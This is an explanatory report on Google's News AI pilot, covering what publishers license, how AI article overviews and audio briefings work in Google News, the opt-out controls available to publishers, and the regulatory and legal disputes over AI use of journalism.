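# Google's News AI pilot: what publishers license and what Google pays for

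## What is Google's News AI pilot, and who takes part?

Google's News AI pilot is a commercial programme in which Google pays news publishers for extra rights to their journalism and uses it to test AI features. It began in December 2025. By October 2026, more than 400 publications worldwide were taking part, including CNN, Axios, the Guardian and the Financial Times. The tests Google has described take place in Google News, its website and app for browsing headlines from many publishers. They involve AI-written overviews of single articles and spoken news briefings.

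Google and the publishers call the extra permissions "enhanced content rights". No public document defines the phrase, and no contract has come to light. What is known about the programme comes from announcements by Google and publishers, and from press reports, some of which rely on unnamed sources. In *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, a Google policy post of June 2026, Erickson wrote that the company pays for enhanced content rights and for "specialized delivery methods", which are ways of sending it content other than its crawling of public web pages. In return, Google also works with publishers on experimental features and explores whether AI can bring them more engaged readers. When CNN joined, its executive Sam Felix said in a press release, reproduced in Editor and Publisher's *CNN announces AI partnership with Google*, that the network was "being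 compensated for the delivery and use" of its intellectual property in connection with AI products.

### Licences, traffic and the uses of an article

A content licence is a copyright holder's permission to use a work in ways the law otherwise reserves to the holder. The publisher keeps the copyright. The licence normally sets out which articles it covers, what the other party may do with them, for how long and at what price. A publisher can permit one use and withhold another, so the permitted uses matter as much as the price. For AI products, the uses to distinguish are display, grounding and training. A local newspaper article about next year's school budget can illustrate all three.

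Google News usually shows an article's headline, a link and perhaps a short extract. An extended display right is permission to show more than that. Google News also has a page for each publication's articles, and Google shows the pilot's article overviews on these pages.

Grounding happens while an AI system is answering a question. For example, if someone asks how much the school district will spend next year, the system searches for current pages, finds the newspaper's article and passes the text to the AI model along with the question. The model then bases its answer on the article. This doesn't change the model itself, so if the system later loses access to the article, it can no longer ground new answers in it.

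Training happens earlier, when a developer builds or updates the model. The developer uses the article, along with a vast number of other texts, to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it will write. The finished model does not need to look up the article, and its answers usually do not show which texts shaped them. When a publisher's licence expires, Google can stop displaying an article and stop grounding answers on it, but removing the article's influence from a model already trained on it is much harder.

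Google pays for some of these uses under programmes separate from the News AI pilot. Erickson listed Extended News Previews, under which Google pays European publications to display their content in Search, and a test of payments to websites whose content helps ground AI answers. The scope of the pilot's enhanced rights is less clear. Katz (2026) reports in *CNN Strikes Multiyear AI Content Deal With Google* that CNN did not disclose whether its agreement includes training rights.

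Publishers also care about referral traffic, the visits they get through links on other services, because visitors see advertisements and some subscribe. A reader who finds a full answer on Google's own page has less reason to click through. Tobitt (2026), in *Google promises 'more focused deals' with news publishers*, cited figures from the audience-measurement company Chartbeat in which traffic from Google Search to publishers worldwide fell by a third in 2025. But Arun Venkataraman, who leads Google's research partnerships with the news industry, said that Google's internal data showed no overall fall in referrals from search, and that visits were spreading across a wider range of sources. Both accounts could be true, since a large publisher can lose visits while the total holds steady. A licence fee could replace some of the income such a publisher loses.

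### From about 20 outlets to more than 400

In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Google wanted to license content from about 20 national news outlets for its AI products, which was the first public sign of a programme like this. GuruFocus' *Google's AI Licensing Deal with 20 News Outlets*, an investor site's summary of the Bloomberg story, described deals with terms that would vary by product and outlet, and gave AI Overviews (the AI-written answers at the top of Google's search results) and the Gemini chatbot as examples. Google's later announcement did not mention those talks. The timing and subject make it reasonable to infer that they led to the pilot, but this is only an inference, and the features Google announced were in Google News.

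Stein and Zaidi (2025) announced the pilot on 10 December 2025 in *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*, alongside changes to Search. Robby Stein runs product for Google Search and Jaffer Zaidi runs its news partnerships. They named nine partners from eight countries, including Der Spiegel in Germany and Kompas in Indonesia, and said there were others, without giving a total. They also described separate partnerships with the Associated Press, Estadão in Brazil, Antara in Indonesia and Yonhap in South Korea, which supply real-time information to the Gemini app, but did not present these four organisations as members of the News AI pilot.

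The Financial Times followed two months later. Its chief executive, Jon Slade, told a London conference on 11 February 2026 that the paper had signed a deal "licensing FT journalism into a series of AI pilot projects". He said the paper did not yet know precisely where the deal would lead. At the same event Sulina Connal, who leads Google's news and books partnerships in Europe, said Google was testing different kinds of deal and intended to pursue both "a slightly more scaled approach" and more focused agreements.

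The scaled approach soon brought in more publications. In a June policy post, Erickson put the programme at more than 200 publications and forecast further expansion in 2026 and 2027. Google gave the same figure to the trade publication Press Gazette in early August, as reported in Ponsford's *The prisoner's dilemma* (2026). On 15 October, Google announced a total of 400 in *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026), and a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google's AI news program* (2026), put it at more than 400. No later total had surfaced by early December 2026.

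Each of these figures is a minimum, so the actual increase from August to October could be somewhat smaller or larger than 200. The pilot is still small compared with Google's older payment programmes. Erickson counted more than 5,500 European publications in Extended News Previews and more than 2,800 partners in News Showcase, which has paid publishers since 2020 to supply curated panels of stories. With 400 publications, the pilot is about one-seventh the size of Showcase.

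### Who has joined

The partners named at the launch were mostly large national news organisations, while those named in October are more varied. *Google ニュース「News AI pilot program」世界400以上のメディアに拡大* (石井, 2026), an article on the Japanese technology site Jetstream, gives the fullest list. Four of the names are national or international: CNN, a television network with a large digital business; Axios, an American news site built around short articles and newsletters; the business magazine Forbes; and the Financial Times.

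The others are local or regional American publishers. The Texas Tribune is a non-profit newsroom that covers politics and policy in one state. The Post and Courier is a daily newspaper in Charleston, South Carolina. Oil City News is a digital outlet in Casper, Wyoming, and Shaw Media publishes a group of community newspapers in Illinois. A small newsroom has far less bargaining power than CNN and may have signed on quite different terms, but the public record does not allow a comparison. CNN's agreement runs for several years, but Sicurella (2026) reported in *CNN signs AI partnership with Google to license its content* that its terms remain undisclosed.

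The October announcement also doesn't reliably show when each publisher signed. Reuters and Jetstream both listed the Financial Times among the organisations that had just joined, eight months after Slade announced the newspaper's deal. Some of the other publishers named in October may also have signed earlier without announcing it.

Another large publisher, Reach, made its agreement public two days before Google's announcement. Reach owns the Mirror, the Express and many local titles in Britain and Ireland. *Reach signs Google AI partnership for UK and Irish news content* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) described the deal as part of the News AI pilot. The article is an AI-assisted summary of a report in the trade magazine InPublishing, though it quotes executives from both companies.

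| Made public | Participants | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Infobae (Argentina), Folha de S. Paulo (Brazil), Der Spiegel (Germany), The Times of India (India), Kompas (Indonesia), El País (Spain), The Guardian (UK), The Washington Post and The Washington Examiner (US) | Stein and Zaidi |
| 11 February 2026 | Financial Times | Tobitt |
| 13 October 2026 | Reach (UK and Ireland titles) | Abu-Fadel |
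| 15 October 2026 | Axios, CNN, Forbes, Oil City News, Post and Courier, Shaw Media, Texas Tribune | 石井 |

It is unclear how Google chooses its partners. Press Gazette asked the company in the summer of 2026 how publishers qualify. In the reply that Ponsford printed, Google gave no criteria and said only that it works with "a wide range of publishers". Ponsford wrote that Google was offering confidential AI deals to most major news publishers in the UK. Jason Kint, who heads Digital Content Next, an American trade body for online publishers, said the offer was going to every News Showcase partner in the country. Kint is a critic of the deals and does not speak for Google, but if the claim is right, publishers mainly join through an existing commercial relationship with Google, at least in Britain. According to Jetstream, the programme was not running in Japan as of mid-October.

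### Why 400 publications are not 400 companies

The table lists 18 names, counting Reach and Shaw Media as one each. Google's total of 400 is a count of publications, and one company can own many of them, so the 18 names may represent more than 18 of the 400.

The clearest case is Reach, whose agreement covers news content across its whole UK and Ireland portfolio, although the announcement does not list the titles. Decision Marketing's *Reach brings in GenAI tool to combat Google Overviews* puts that portfolio at more than 120 brands, including the Manchester Evening News, BelfastLive and the national papers. If Google counted each brand as a publication, this contract would supply about 30 per cent of a total of 400. The number of brands is approximate and may be falling. *Reach to cut editorial team by further 160 jobs* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Reach proposed closing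 three of its websites, Kent Live, Aberdeen Live and Galway Beo.

It is unknown whether Google counts this way. Press accounts of the October announcement give no counting rule and leave unclear whether the total includes Reach. One title's participation also doesn't show that its sister titles take part. For example, Cox Enterprises owns both Axios and the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Sicurella, who writes for the Journal-Constitution and disclosed this connection, named Axios as a partner in the pilot but not the Journal-Constitution.

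The apparent doubling between August and October could therefore mean that many small, independent publishers each negotiated a deal with Google, or that a few large groups signed contracts covering hundreds of newsrooms. Far more owners would have chosen to take part in the first case.

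## What do readers see in Google News because of the pilot?

Readers can see the pilot in two Google News features, article overviews and audio briefings. Google introduced both as experiments in December 2025, and 石井 reported in October 2026 that the company was still testing them.

### Article overviews

Article overviews appear only on participating publications' Google News pages, not elsewhere in Google News or in Search, according to Computing's trade-press report *Google launches pilot of AI-powered article overviews on select news*. Someone who only scrolls through headlines on the Google News home screen would therefore not see them.

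The best public description comes from Glenn Gabe, a consultant who advises websites on search traffic. On 11 December 2025, the day after the launch, he noticed the overviews on the Washington Post's page and posted images of them. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google News AI-Powered Article Overviews Go Live For Some Publishers* (2025) reproduced the images and his notes. The label "Story previews" appeared at the top with a disclaimer about the use of AI. Readers could preview the article and follow a prominent link to it. No later description as detailed had surfaced by early December 2026, so the design may have changed.

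In the launch post, Stein and Zaidi promised "clear attribution" and links to articles. Attribution is fairly simple here because everything on the Post's page comes from the Post and each preview covers one article. The public descriptions do not cover articles behind a paywall. If an overview summarises text that only subscribers can read, it gives away some of what the newspaper sells.

Suppose the local newspaper's article on the school budget begins, "The school board voted on Tuesday to cut two bus routes." Without an overview, Google News might show a short extract that copies that sentence. The extract might leave out something important, but the words would be the reporter's own. An overview could combine the vote, the size of the deficit and the parents' objections from different parts of the article in new sentences. That could give the reader a better idea of the whole article,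 but it could also introduce a mistake that the newspaper never made, such as describing the cut as a proposal when the board had already approved it.

Article overviews are also easy to confuse with AI Overviews in Google Search. An AI Overview answers a query and can combine material from many websites, including those of publishers outside the pilot. An article overview appears without a query, while the reader is browsing articles from a publication they have chosen. Google has a similar feature in Discover, the news feed in its search app, where it began adding AI summaries in July 2025. Computing described these as recaps of a story that cite several outlets and show their logos.

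### Audio briefings

The audio briefing reached Android phones about a week after Google announced it. 9to5Google's *‘Google News Audio Briefing’ rolling out with new Listen tab on Android* describes the first version. A fourth tab, "Listen", appeared at the bottom of the Google News app, and tapping it opened an audio player. The briefing for 17 December lasted 13 minutes and covered six stories. Two AI hosts presented it as a conversation and introduced themselves as AI at the start. The player's menu carried a notice that AI had generated the briefing and could make mistakes.

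Listeners could jump back 15 seconds, forward 30 seconds or straight to the next story, and the briefing kept playing while they used other apps. Android Authority's *Google News now reads your headlines aloud, but there’s a catch* adds that playback speed ranged from 0.75 to 2 times normal. Google offered the feature only to people whose Google News region was set to the United States, though users elsewhere could get it by changing that setting.

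The player credits sources on the screen. While a story plays, the app shows a headline and a button marked "See featured article". A second button opens Full Coverage, Google News's page of other reports on the same event. One article therefore gets the most visible link, even if the hosts have drawn on several. People who listen without looking at the screen see neither button, and it is unclear whether the hosts name each publication aloud.

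It is also unclear how much the briefings depend on the pilot's members. In December, 9to5Google wrote that the featured articles came from publications in the programme. But the hosts' introduction credited "dozens of newsrooms", and Google had by then named only nine partners, though it said there were others. In August 2026 Loew, who manages Google's work with websites that appear in Search, described the pilot's contribution more narrowly. In *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News*, Loew (2026) promised "deeper dives into key stories" thanks to the participating publishers. This may mean that Google can cover a story briefly using many sources and uses the pilot's licensed articles when it wants to go into detail, but Google has not confirmed this.

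The same August post announced that listeners could choose their briefing's topics. PhoneArena's *Google now allows you to customize what you see and hear* explains that Android app users can select broad categories such as business, sports or entertainment from the Listen tab, and then narrower ones such as film or music. They can also pick preferred sources, whose stories then come up more often. This could matter to publishers, since a loyal reader can give a newspaper more of the briefing than Google's own selection would.

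Google has also worked on a written version of the audio briefing. In March 2026, Android Authority's *Google News could soon give you a convenient new way* (2026) reported that the site's journalists had found an unreleased transcript button in the app's code and switched it on. The button opened the briefing's full text. The public app did not have the button at the time, and the article gave no release date.

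### Do the features extend to the Gemini app?

Google's launch post puts both features in Google News and treats its Gemini partnerships as separate from the pilot. PYMNTS's June 2026 report *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training*, summarising a story in The Information, stated that the pilot's article overviews appear in the Gemini chatbot as well as Google News. The Information's story cited an unnamed source. Google's statement to The Information, as PYMNTS quoted it, mentioned neither product.

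These accounts may describe different times, since Google could have extended the overviews to Gemini after the launch. The source may also have been describing what the contracts allow, which can include more products than Google has added the features to so far. Gabe's images show a pilot overview in Google News, but no public description shows what one looks like in Gemini.

Availability also varies by country. The briefings launched first in the United States, and in August PhoneArena still warned readers that the customisation options might not have reached their area.

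### "More context before they click through"

Stein and Zaidi wrote that the overviews are meant "to give people more context before they click through". This wording implies that readers will click through, but whether they do depends on what they want and how much of it the overview supplies.

The same overview can lead one reader to skip an article and another to open it. For example, two parents might see the headline "School board approves budget" on the local newspaper's Google News page. The first wants to know whether the board has kept the after-school programme. If the overview answers this, the parent has no need to open the article, and the newspaper loses a visit it might have had with the headline alone. The second parent would have scrolled past the headline, but learns from the overview that two bus routes will close and clicks to find out which ones.

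How much reason readers have to open an article depends on the length and content of the overview and on the kind of journalism. A preview that explains why a story matters leaves more to read than one that lists all the main facts. A short report of a vote or a football result may contain little beyond what fits in a summary, while a long investigation or an opinion column offers details and a way of writing that a summary cannot replace. Publishers might also gain even with fewer visits if the remaining readers stay longer or subscribe more often, which could be what Google means by "more engaged audiences".

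Audio briefings raise a similar problem. Some people listen while driving or cooking, when they could not read an article, so a briefing could bring them a publisher's work without replacing a visit to its site. However, they also cannot easily tap a link. Other listeners may use the briefing in place of their usual morning visit to a news site. PPC Land, a marketing news site, raised this possibility in its report on the launch, noting that briefings let people take in articles without going to publishers' websites.

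Commentators doubted from the start that the overviews would help traffic. When Greg Sterling, an analyst of the search business, asked whether they would reduce clicks to the participating sites, Gabe replied that the publishers were at least being paid. Computing reported that Google acknowledged click-through rates might fall, but Google's launch post contains no such acknowledgement. According to MediaPost, Pew Research found that people who see an AI summary in Search are much less likely to click on other links, but someone browsing a newspaper's page may behave differently from someone who has asked a question.

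Google could easily test the overviews directly by showing them to only a randomly chosen half of the visitors to a publication's page, then comparing how many people in each group opened an article, how long they read and how many subscribed. For the audio briefings, it could also count how many stories people finish and how often they tap through to the article.

Google does not appear to have published any results of this kind. The launch post came too early to include them, but Loew's August post, eight months into the pilot, also included no figures for listening or for clicks from the briefings, and 石井's account of the October announcement mentions none. Google does release such numbers for other features. In the launch post, Stein and Zaidi wrote that people who choose a website as a preferred source in Search click through to it twice as often on average.

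Participants may be learning more in private. Toolradar's *Google AI in the Media*, an index of press coverage, lists a Digiday article of 20 October 2026 with a headline about Forbes looking to the pilot "for insights". This suggests that at least one publisher expects to learn something useful by taking part, though what kind of information it expects is unclear from the listing.

### How accurate are AI summaries of news?

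No public study has measured how often the pilot's overviews or briefings contain errors. The nearest large study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, covered chatbots. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, carried it out with the BBC and released it in October 2025. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about current events in 14 languages. Journalists from the broadcasters then rated more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

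They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that sourcing was the most common weakness, with serious problems such as missing or incorrect attributions in 31 per cent of answers, while 20 per cent had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. An answer could have both. Google's Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, more than double the rate of the other assistants, largely because of poor sourcing.

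Those rates should not be applied to the pilot. An assistant has to find suitable articles, decide which to trust, combine them and credit each claim to the right outlet. An article overview starts from one known article on the publisher's own page, which removes most chances for the sourcing errors that lowered Gemini's score. The model can still misread the article or omit an important qualification. Audio briefings may be closer to what the EBU tested, because the hosts condense several stories and may use more than one source for each. The study is also more than a year old, and Google has since released newer Gemini models. The EBU had already noted improvements since an earlier BBC study, though the two studies differed too much to compare directly.

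A smaller, more recent test looked at a different weakness, repeating foreign propaganda. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly corrected the falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse, according to *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026). This test did not cover the pilot either, and its questions contained false premises, which an AI summarizing a sound newspaper article does not have to deal with.

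An error in Google Discover is closer to what could go wrong in an article overview. CJR, a journalism review based at Columbia University, reported that Google generated the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" to promote an article in which the technology magazine PCMag reported the opposite. Google said such lines are titles for trending topics, but CJR observed that they look like headlines and often link to just one story. If an article overview reversed a story this way, readers who didn't click through would probably attribute the mistake to the newspaper whose page they were on. It is unclear whether publishers in the pilot can check overviews before they appear, or how quickly they can have one corrected.

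## What can Google do with news articles without a deal?

Most news publishers have no contract under the pilot, but Google uses their articles anyway. It indexes articles that are openly available on the web, shows headlines and short extracts from them, uses them for AI answers in Search and the Gemini app, and trains models on them. Publishers can refuse each of these uses, though some refusals harm them far more than others. An "enhanced" right has to give Google something beyond these uses, or at least make one of them more secure by getting the publisher's agreement to it.

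### Indexing, headlines and extracts

Googlebot, the crawler for Google Search, visits web pages and copies their text. Google stores the text in an index and searches it when somebody types a query. Once a local newspaper's article on the school budget is in the index, Search can show its headline and link, usually with a line or two of text.

In the United States, Google can rely on fair use, the rule in copyright law that allows some copying without permission. In 2015, a federal appeals court accepted this defence for Google's scanning of millions of books, which Google made searchable and showed in short snippets. European Union law gives press publishers a separate right over online use of their articles but exempts links and "very short extracts". Google pays publishers for some of what it displays in Europe through Extended News Previews. Copyright protects an article's wording but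 not the facts it reports, such as a board's decision to cut two bus routes, so a publisher will find it harder to challenge a summary in new words than a copied paragraph.

The oldest way to refuse is robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on a website. Each rule in it names a crawler and lists the parts of the site that the crawler should not visit. The file can't block crawlers, so it works only if a crawler's owner respects it, as Google undertakes to do. According to Google's crawler documentation, a rule for Googlebot applies to Search, while one for Googlebot-News applies to the Google News website and app. The Googlebot-News rule does not affect the News tab in Search. Google corrected this point in April 2025, according to its *Changelog*.

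A publisher that wants to leave Search altogether can put a "noindex" tag in the code of its pages. Googlebot has to fetch a page to see the tag, so the tag may not work if the site also blocks Googlebot in robots.txt.

Other tags limit the extract and leave the link in place. "Nosnippet" forbids any extract from the page, "max-snippet" sets a maximum number of characters, and "data-nosnippet" protects a marked passage. A publisher can send some of the same instructions through the X-Robots-Tag, which the server sends along with a file, so it also works for documents such as PDFs. In October 2026, Google added several of these options to its help document on sharing content with Search, according to *Google Updates Control What You Share With Google Search Doc* (Schwartz, 2026).

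Removing the extract can greatly reduce a publisher's clicks. According to Digiday's *Google has drawn its AI payment lines*, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, warned in 2019 that results with only a title, address and thumbnail would get 45 per cent fewer clicks. Walker was arguing against a European copyright reform, so he had reason to stress the harm. The figure also predates AI answers in Search. Still, few newspapers would risk losing even half that share of their clicks.

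### AI Overviews and AI Mode

Google's AI answers in Search draw on pages from the same index. According to Google's guide for website owners, the model can run several related searches at once. If a parent asks how the new school budget will affect a ten-year-old, it might search separately for bus routes, class sizes and after-school care. The newspaper's article could then contribute to the answer even if its headline contains none of the parent's words. AI Mode, unlike AI Overviews, lets people ask follow-up questions in a conversation.

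For about two years, publishers had no way to refuse these uses without damaging their ordinary search results. Google can use a page in an AI answer only if the page is eligible for an extract, so publishers could keep it out with nosnippet, but that had the drawback described above. Their other choice was to leave Search. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Thought On Six Options For Publishers Controlling AI* (2025) described a document from the US government's monopoly case against Google. In the document, Google staff weighed six options, ranging from no new control to an opt-out for AI Overviews alone.

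Google announced a separate control in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* (3 June 2026) and began testing it with some British sites. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide* (2026) reports that it has been available to all websites since 31 August. The control covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI Overviews in Discover. Google News and the Gemini app are not listed, so it does not appear to apply to the pilot's article overviews.

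To use the control, a publisher proves to Google that it owns the site, then opens "Search generative AI" in the settings of Search Console, Google's free dashboard for website owners. Google's help page, *Search generative AI control*, lists three choices: include the site (the default), exclude it, or inherit the choice made for a larger part of the same site. An exclusion usually takes effect within a few days, and Google does not use it as a ranking signal in the rest of Search. Owners can exclude a whole domain or a single folder, so a newspaper that keeps its investigations in their own folder could exclude those and still include its football reports.

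An excluded site gets no links or visits from the AI features. Google said in June that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than one billion. John Shehata, who advises publishers on search traffic, thinks exclusion will probably also remove a site from the Top Stories panel of news links when that panel appears inside an AI Overview. According to Search Engine Journal, Google has not confirmed this.

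The larger problem is that one publisher's refusal doesn't remove the AI answer. Google says on the help page that content from other sites will still be available and "may appear similar to yours". Suppose the school budget article would get 1,000 visits from Search without an AI Overview. With one, it gets 600 through the ordinary link and 50 through a link in the overview. If the newspaper opts out and Google writes the overview from a local radio station's report instead, the newspaper keeps the 600 and loses the 50. It gets back to 1,000 only if Google shows no overview because nobody else covered the meeting.

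These numbers are invented, but PPC Land cited studies in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 34.5 to 54.6 per cent. If the loss is near that range, most publishers gain little by opting out alone but could gain a lot if all their competitors opted out too. A newspaper with exclusive reporting has more to bargain with, at least until other outlets repeat its findings.

Publishers also lack some of the information they need to decide. Search Console now counts how often a site's pages appear in AI features, but at the end of August it did not report how many people clicked. In early December, Google's guide advised site owners to look for pages with a high click-through rate. Google may have added click figures for AI features since August, or the advice may refer to the older report on Search as a whole.

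### Gemini and training

The Search Console control does not stop Google from training on a site's articles. For that, publishers have Google-Extended, which *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a robots.txt token. No separate crawler visits the site under that name. Googlebot still collects the page for Search, and Google checks the token's rule to decide what else it may do with the text. The newspaper would need only two lines in its robots.txt file, one naming Google-Extended and one disallowing the whole site.

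According to Erickson, the Google-Extended rule covers both training future Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini app and in Vertex, Google's AI service for software developers. A publisher therefore can't use the rule to refuse training while keeping its links in Gemini's answers. The publisher also can't withdraw articles from models Google has already trained.

Publishers have sometimes disagreed with Google about what the Google-Extended setting does. In October 2024 the Financial Times told a House of Lords committee that the setting applied only to training, and that publishers could prevent grounding only by leaving Search. Katie O'Donovan, a Google policy director, called this inaccurate in Google's *Response to Financial Times letter of 18th October* (2024), saying that the setting stopped grounding in Gemini and Vertex without affecting a site's place in Search. For AI Overviews,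 though, she could point only to the limits on extracts, so the newspaper's complaint still applied to the AI product that most readers would see.

| Use | How to refuse | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|
| Listing in Search | Noindex tag | All visits from Search |
| Text extract in Search | Nosnippet tag | Clicks on the ordinary link, and all appearances in AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| AI Overviews and AI Mode | Search Console control | Links and visits from these features |
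| Grounding in the Gemini app | Google-Extended | Links in Gemini's answers |
| Training of future Gemini models | Google-Extended | Links in Gemini's answers, because the setting covers both uses |

A robots.txt rule applies only to the website that sets it, so if the newspaper lets a regional news portal republish its budget story, the newspaper's Google-Extended rule doesn't cover the portal's copy. Website owners also have to write separate rules for each AI company. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, is considering a shared signal that any developer could read to learn a site's preference about AI training. Google said on 30 October 2026 that it intends to support the signal, and Schwartz (2026), in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, expects this to make things simpler for publishers. If the signal applies only to training,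 it might also let publishers refuse training and still appear in Gemini's answers.

### What Google thinks it should pay for

Google argues that it legally needs no licence to train AI on pages anyone can read. In a policy paper of 25 June 2026, it called training on public web data a "transformative, non-expressive use" and said American courts should continue to treat it as fair use. Search Engine Journal's *Google Claims AI Training Is Fair Use In New Governance Paper* reports that Google also compared a model to an art student who finds inspiration in a gallery. Google wants other countries to protect training through exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text. The EU already has such an exception for lawfully accessible material, but rights holders can opt out of it.

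Roxanne Carter, who leads Google's public policy on copyright, had made a similar case to UK lawmakers before the Search Console control existed. According to Digiday, she argued that training is a statistical analysis of text and that Google does not need a license to train on articles outside a paywall. However, Google would pay for controlled access, which could mean archives, datasets that are not on the open web, direct data feeds, or work that its owner has withheld from training.

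The position is consistent with Google's payments for "specialized delivery methods" in the pilot. But it isn't always clear which pages are open and which are controlled. Many subscription newspapers let Googlebot read the full text of paywalled articles so that Search can index them. It is unclear from Carter's reported remarks whether Google would treat those articles as open.

Carter said Google considers an AI answer "non-expressive" if it has no brand, link or credit to a source, and believes copyright doesn't apply to it. If the answer identifies its source, Google considers it "expressive" and copyright may apply. When lawmakers asked about AI Overviews, Carter didn't clearly answer whether publishers could opt out and still benefit from Search.

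An unnamed media executive told Digiday that this distinction misses the point, because Google gains from the journalism whether or not it credits the source. Oddly, the distinction would also make Google more likely to owe payment for an answer that names the newspaper than for one that conceals where the information came from. Copyright disputes usually depend on whether someone has copied protected wording, which an answer can do with or without a credit.

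Publishers also reject the approach to training. Danielle Coffey, head of the News/Media Alliance, an American trade body, said that what Google is willing to pay for is "mostly immaterial" because the law should decide. Digital Content Next made a related argument in a letter to the Common Crawl Foundation, which collects copies of web pages that AI developers use. "Copyright law is not an opt-out regime," it wrote, meaning that developers should ask for permission first. By that argument, even a perfect version of Google-Extended would still wrongly require publishers to opt out.

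### How regulators and courts could change the default

The UK has gone furthest in regulating publisher controls. On 3 June 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let websites opt out of AI features in Search without a penalty in ordinary results, and to attribute the publisher content it uses. Google announced a new opt-out control the same day. It has until March 2027 to offer the choice page by page, and must report on its compliance every six months during the first year. The CMA also required separate opt-outs for training and for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on selected material. According to The Keyword, a trade site, Google did not address these opt-outs in its announcement.

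None of this obliges Google to pay. The CMA believes it puts publishers in a stronger position to negotiate content deals, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives U.K. Publishers A Way To Opt Out Of AI Search* (2026). A publisher that can refuse has something to sell, but the price may be low while Google can use other sites instead. Page-by-page control could help, because a newspaper could then withhold only its exclusive articles and keep the rest in AI Overviews.

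The European Commission opened an investigation on 9 December 2025, the day before Google announced the pilot. PPC Land reported that the Commission is examining whether Google broke competition rules by using publishers' content for AI without compensating them appropriately or giving them a workable way to refuse. The timing alone is weak evidence that the pilot and the investigation are linked, since Google must have negotiated with its first partners before the investigation opened.

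In July 2026 the Commission asked publishers whether they would use Google's opt-out and what would influence their decision, with replies due by 28 August. Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) reported that the answers could determine the outcome of the case. Stanciuc's *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (2026) argued that an opt-out gives publishers little control if they can't use it without losing traffic.

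In August, a French press association asked France's competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). On 29 October, five French trade groups announced a complaint to the Commission, with evidence gathered since AI Overviews reached France on 22 July. They had not released the complaint or any traffic figures, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*. The Commission's investigation was still open then, and could lead to binding changes or fines of up to 10 per cent of Google's worldwide annual revenue.

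If the Commission accepts the opt-out as sufficient, Google can keep using articles in AI Overviews without payment unless the publisher objects. If it finds that publishers are owed compensation, Google would have to pay for that use, at least in the EU, and publishers could negotiate over the pilot knowing that their articles already earned money in Search.

In September 2025, Penske Media, the owner of Rolling Stone and Variety, sued Google in a US federal court in Washington. It alleges that Google uses its dominance of search to make publishers supply articles for AI Overviews, because they can't risk disappearing from the results. Google has called the claims meritless. The 2026 opt-out may help Google's defence for the period since it became available, but not for earlier years. If Penske wins, Google could have to pay damages and bargain for AI uses separately from indexing. Since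 this is a competition case, it would not by itself decide whether training on open pages is fair use, so Google could still maintain that it needs no licence for such training.

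## What do the "enhanced" rights add, and do they cover AI training?

According to Google's public statements, the enhanced rights add fairly little. They let Google show more of an article, test AI features on it and receive it by means other than web crawling. Journalists citing unnamed sources report that the rights also cover grounding and possibly training. The contract wording, which would settle the question, is not public. In the replies reporters have published, Google neither confirmed nor denied that it asks for training rights.

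### What Google, Reach and CNN have said

Google has used two phrases for what it buys from publishers. The Reach and CNN announcements both use the second, and CNN's also includes a purpose.

| Date | Source | Wording | What it allows on its face | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stein and Zaidi | "extended display rights and content delivery methods like APIs" | Showing more of an article and receiving it through a data feed | How much more, in which products, and whether AI may rewrite it |
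| June 2026 | Erickson | "enhanced content rights and specialized delivery methods" | Some further use of articles, and delivery by means other than crawling | Which uses |
| 13 October 2026 | Abu-Fadel, on Reach | "enhanced content rights" | Some further use of news from Reach's UK and Ireland titles | Which uses and products, and whether the archives are included |
| 15 October 2026 | Editor and Publisher, on CNN | "enhanced content rights enabling experimental features in Google products" | Use of CNN's journalism in tests of new features | Which features and products, and whether building them involves training |

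The December phrase is the narrowest. Displaying an article means showing it to a reader, so an extended display right could cover five paragraphs instead of one. It would not naturally cover training, which happens without any reader seeing the text. "Content rights" is broader and can include the rights to display an article, translate it, turn it into audio or train a model on it.

The wording may have changed only because Google was describing two sets of contracts. Stein and Zaidi used the December phrase for Google's commercial partnerships in general and introduced the pilot in the next paragraph, while Erickson used the June phrase for the pilot.

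"Enhanced" also implies a baseline, which could be what copyright law lets Google do with an article or what the publisher had already granted in an older contract, such as one for News Showcase. If the baseline is the older contract, two publishers with different contracts could both sell "enhanced" rights and give up quite different things.

CNN's wording ties the rights to a purpose, which could limit them. Read strictly, it lets Google use CNN's journalism only as far as an experimental feature requires, and only until the experiment ends. But the phrase "Google products" covers much more than Google News, and Sicurella reported that it was unclear which products would use CNN's content. It is also unclear what happens if Google makes an experimental feature permanent.

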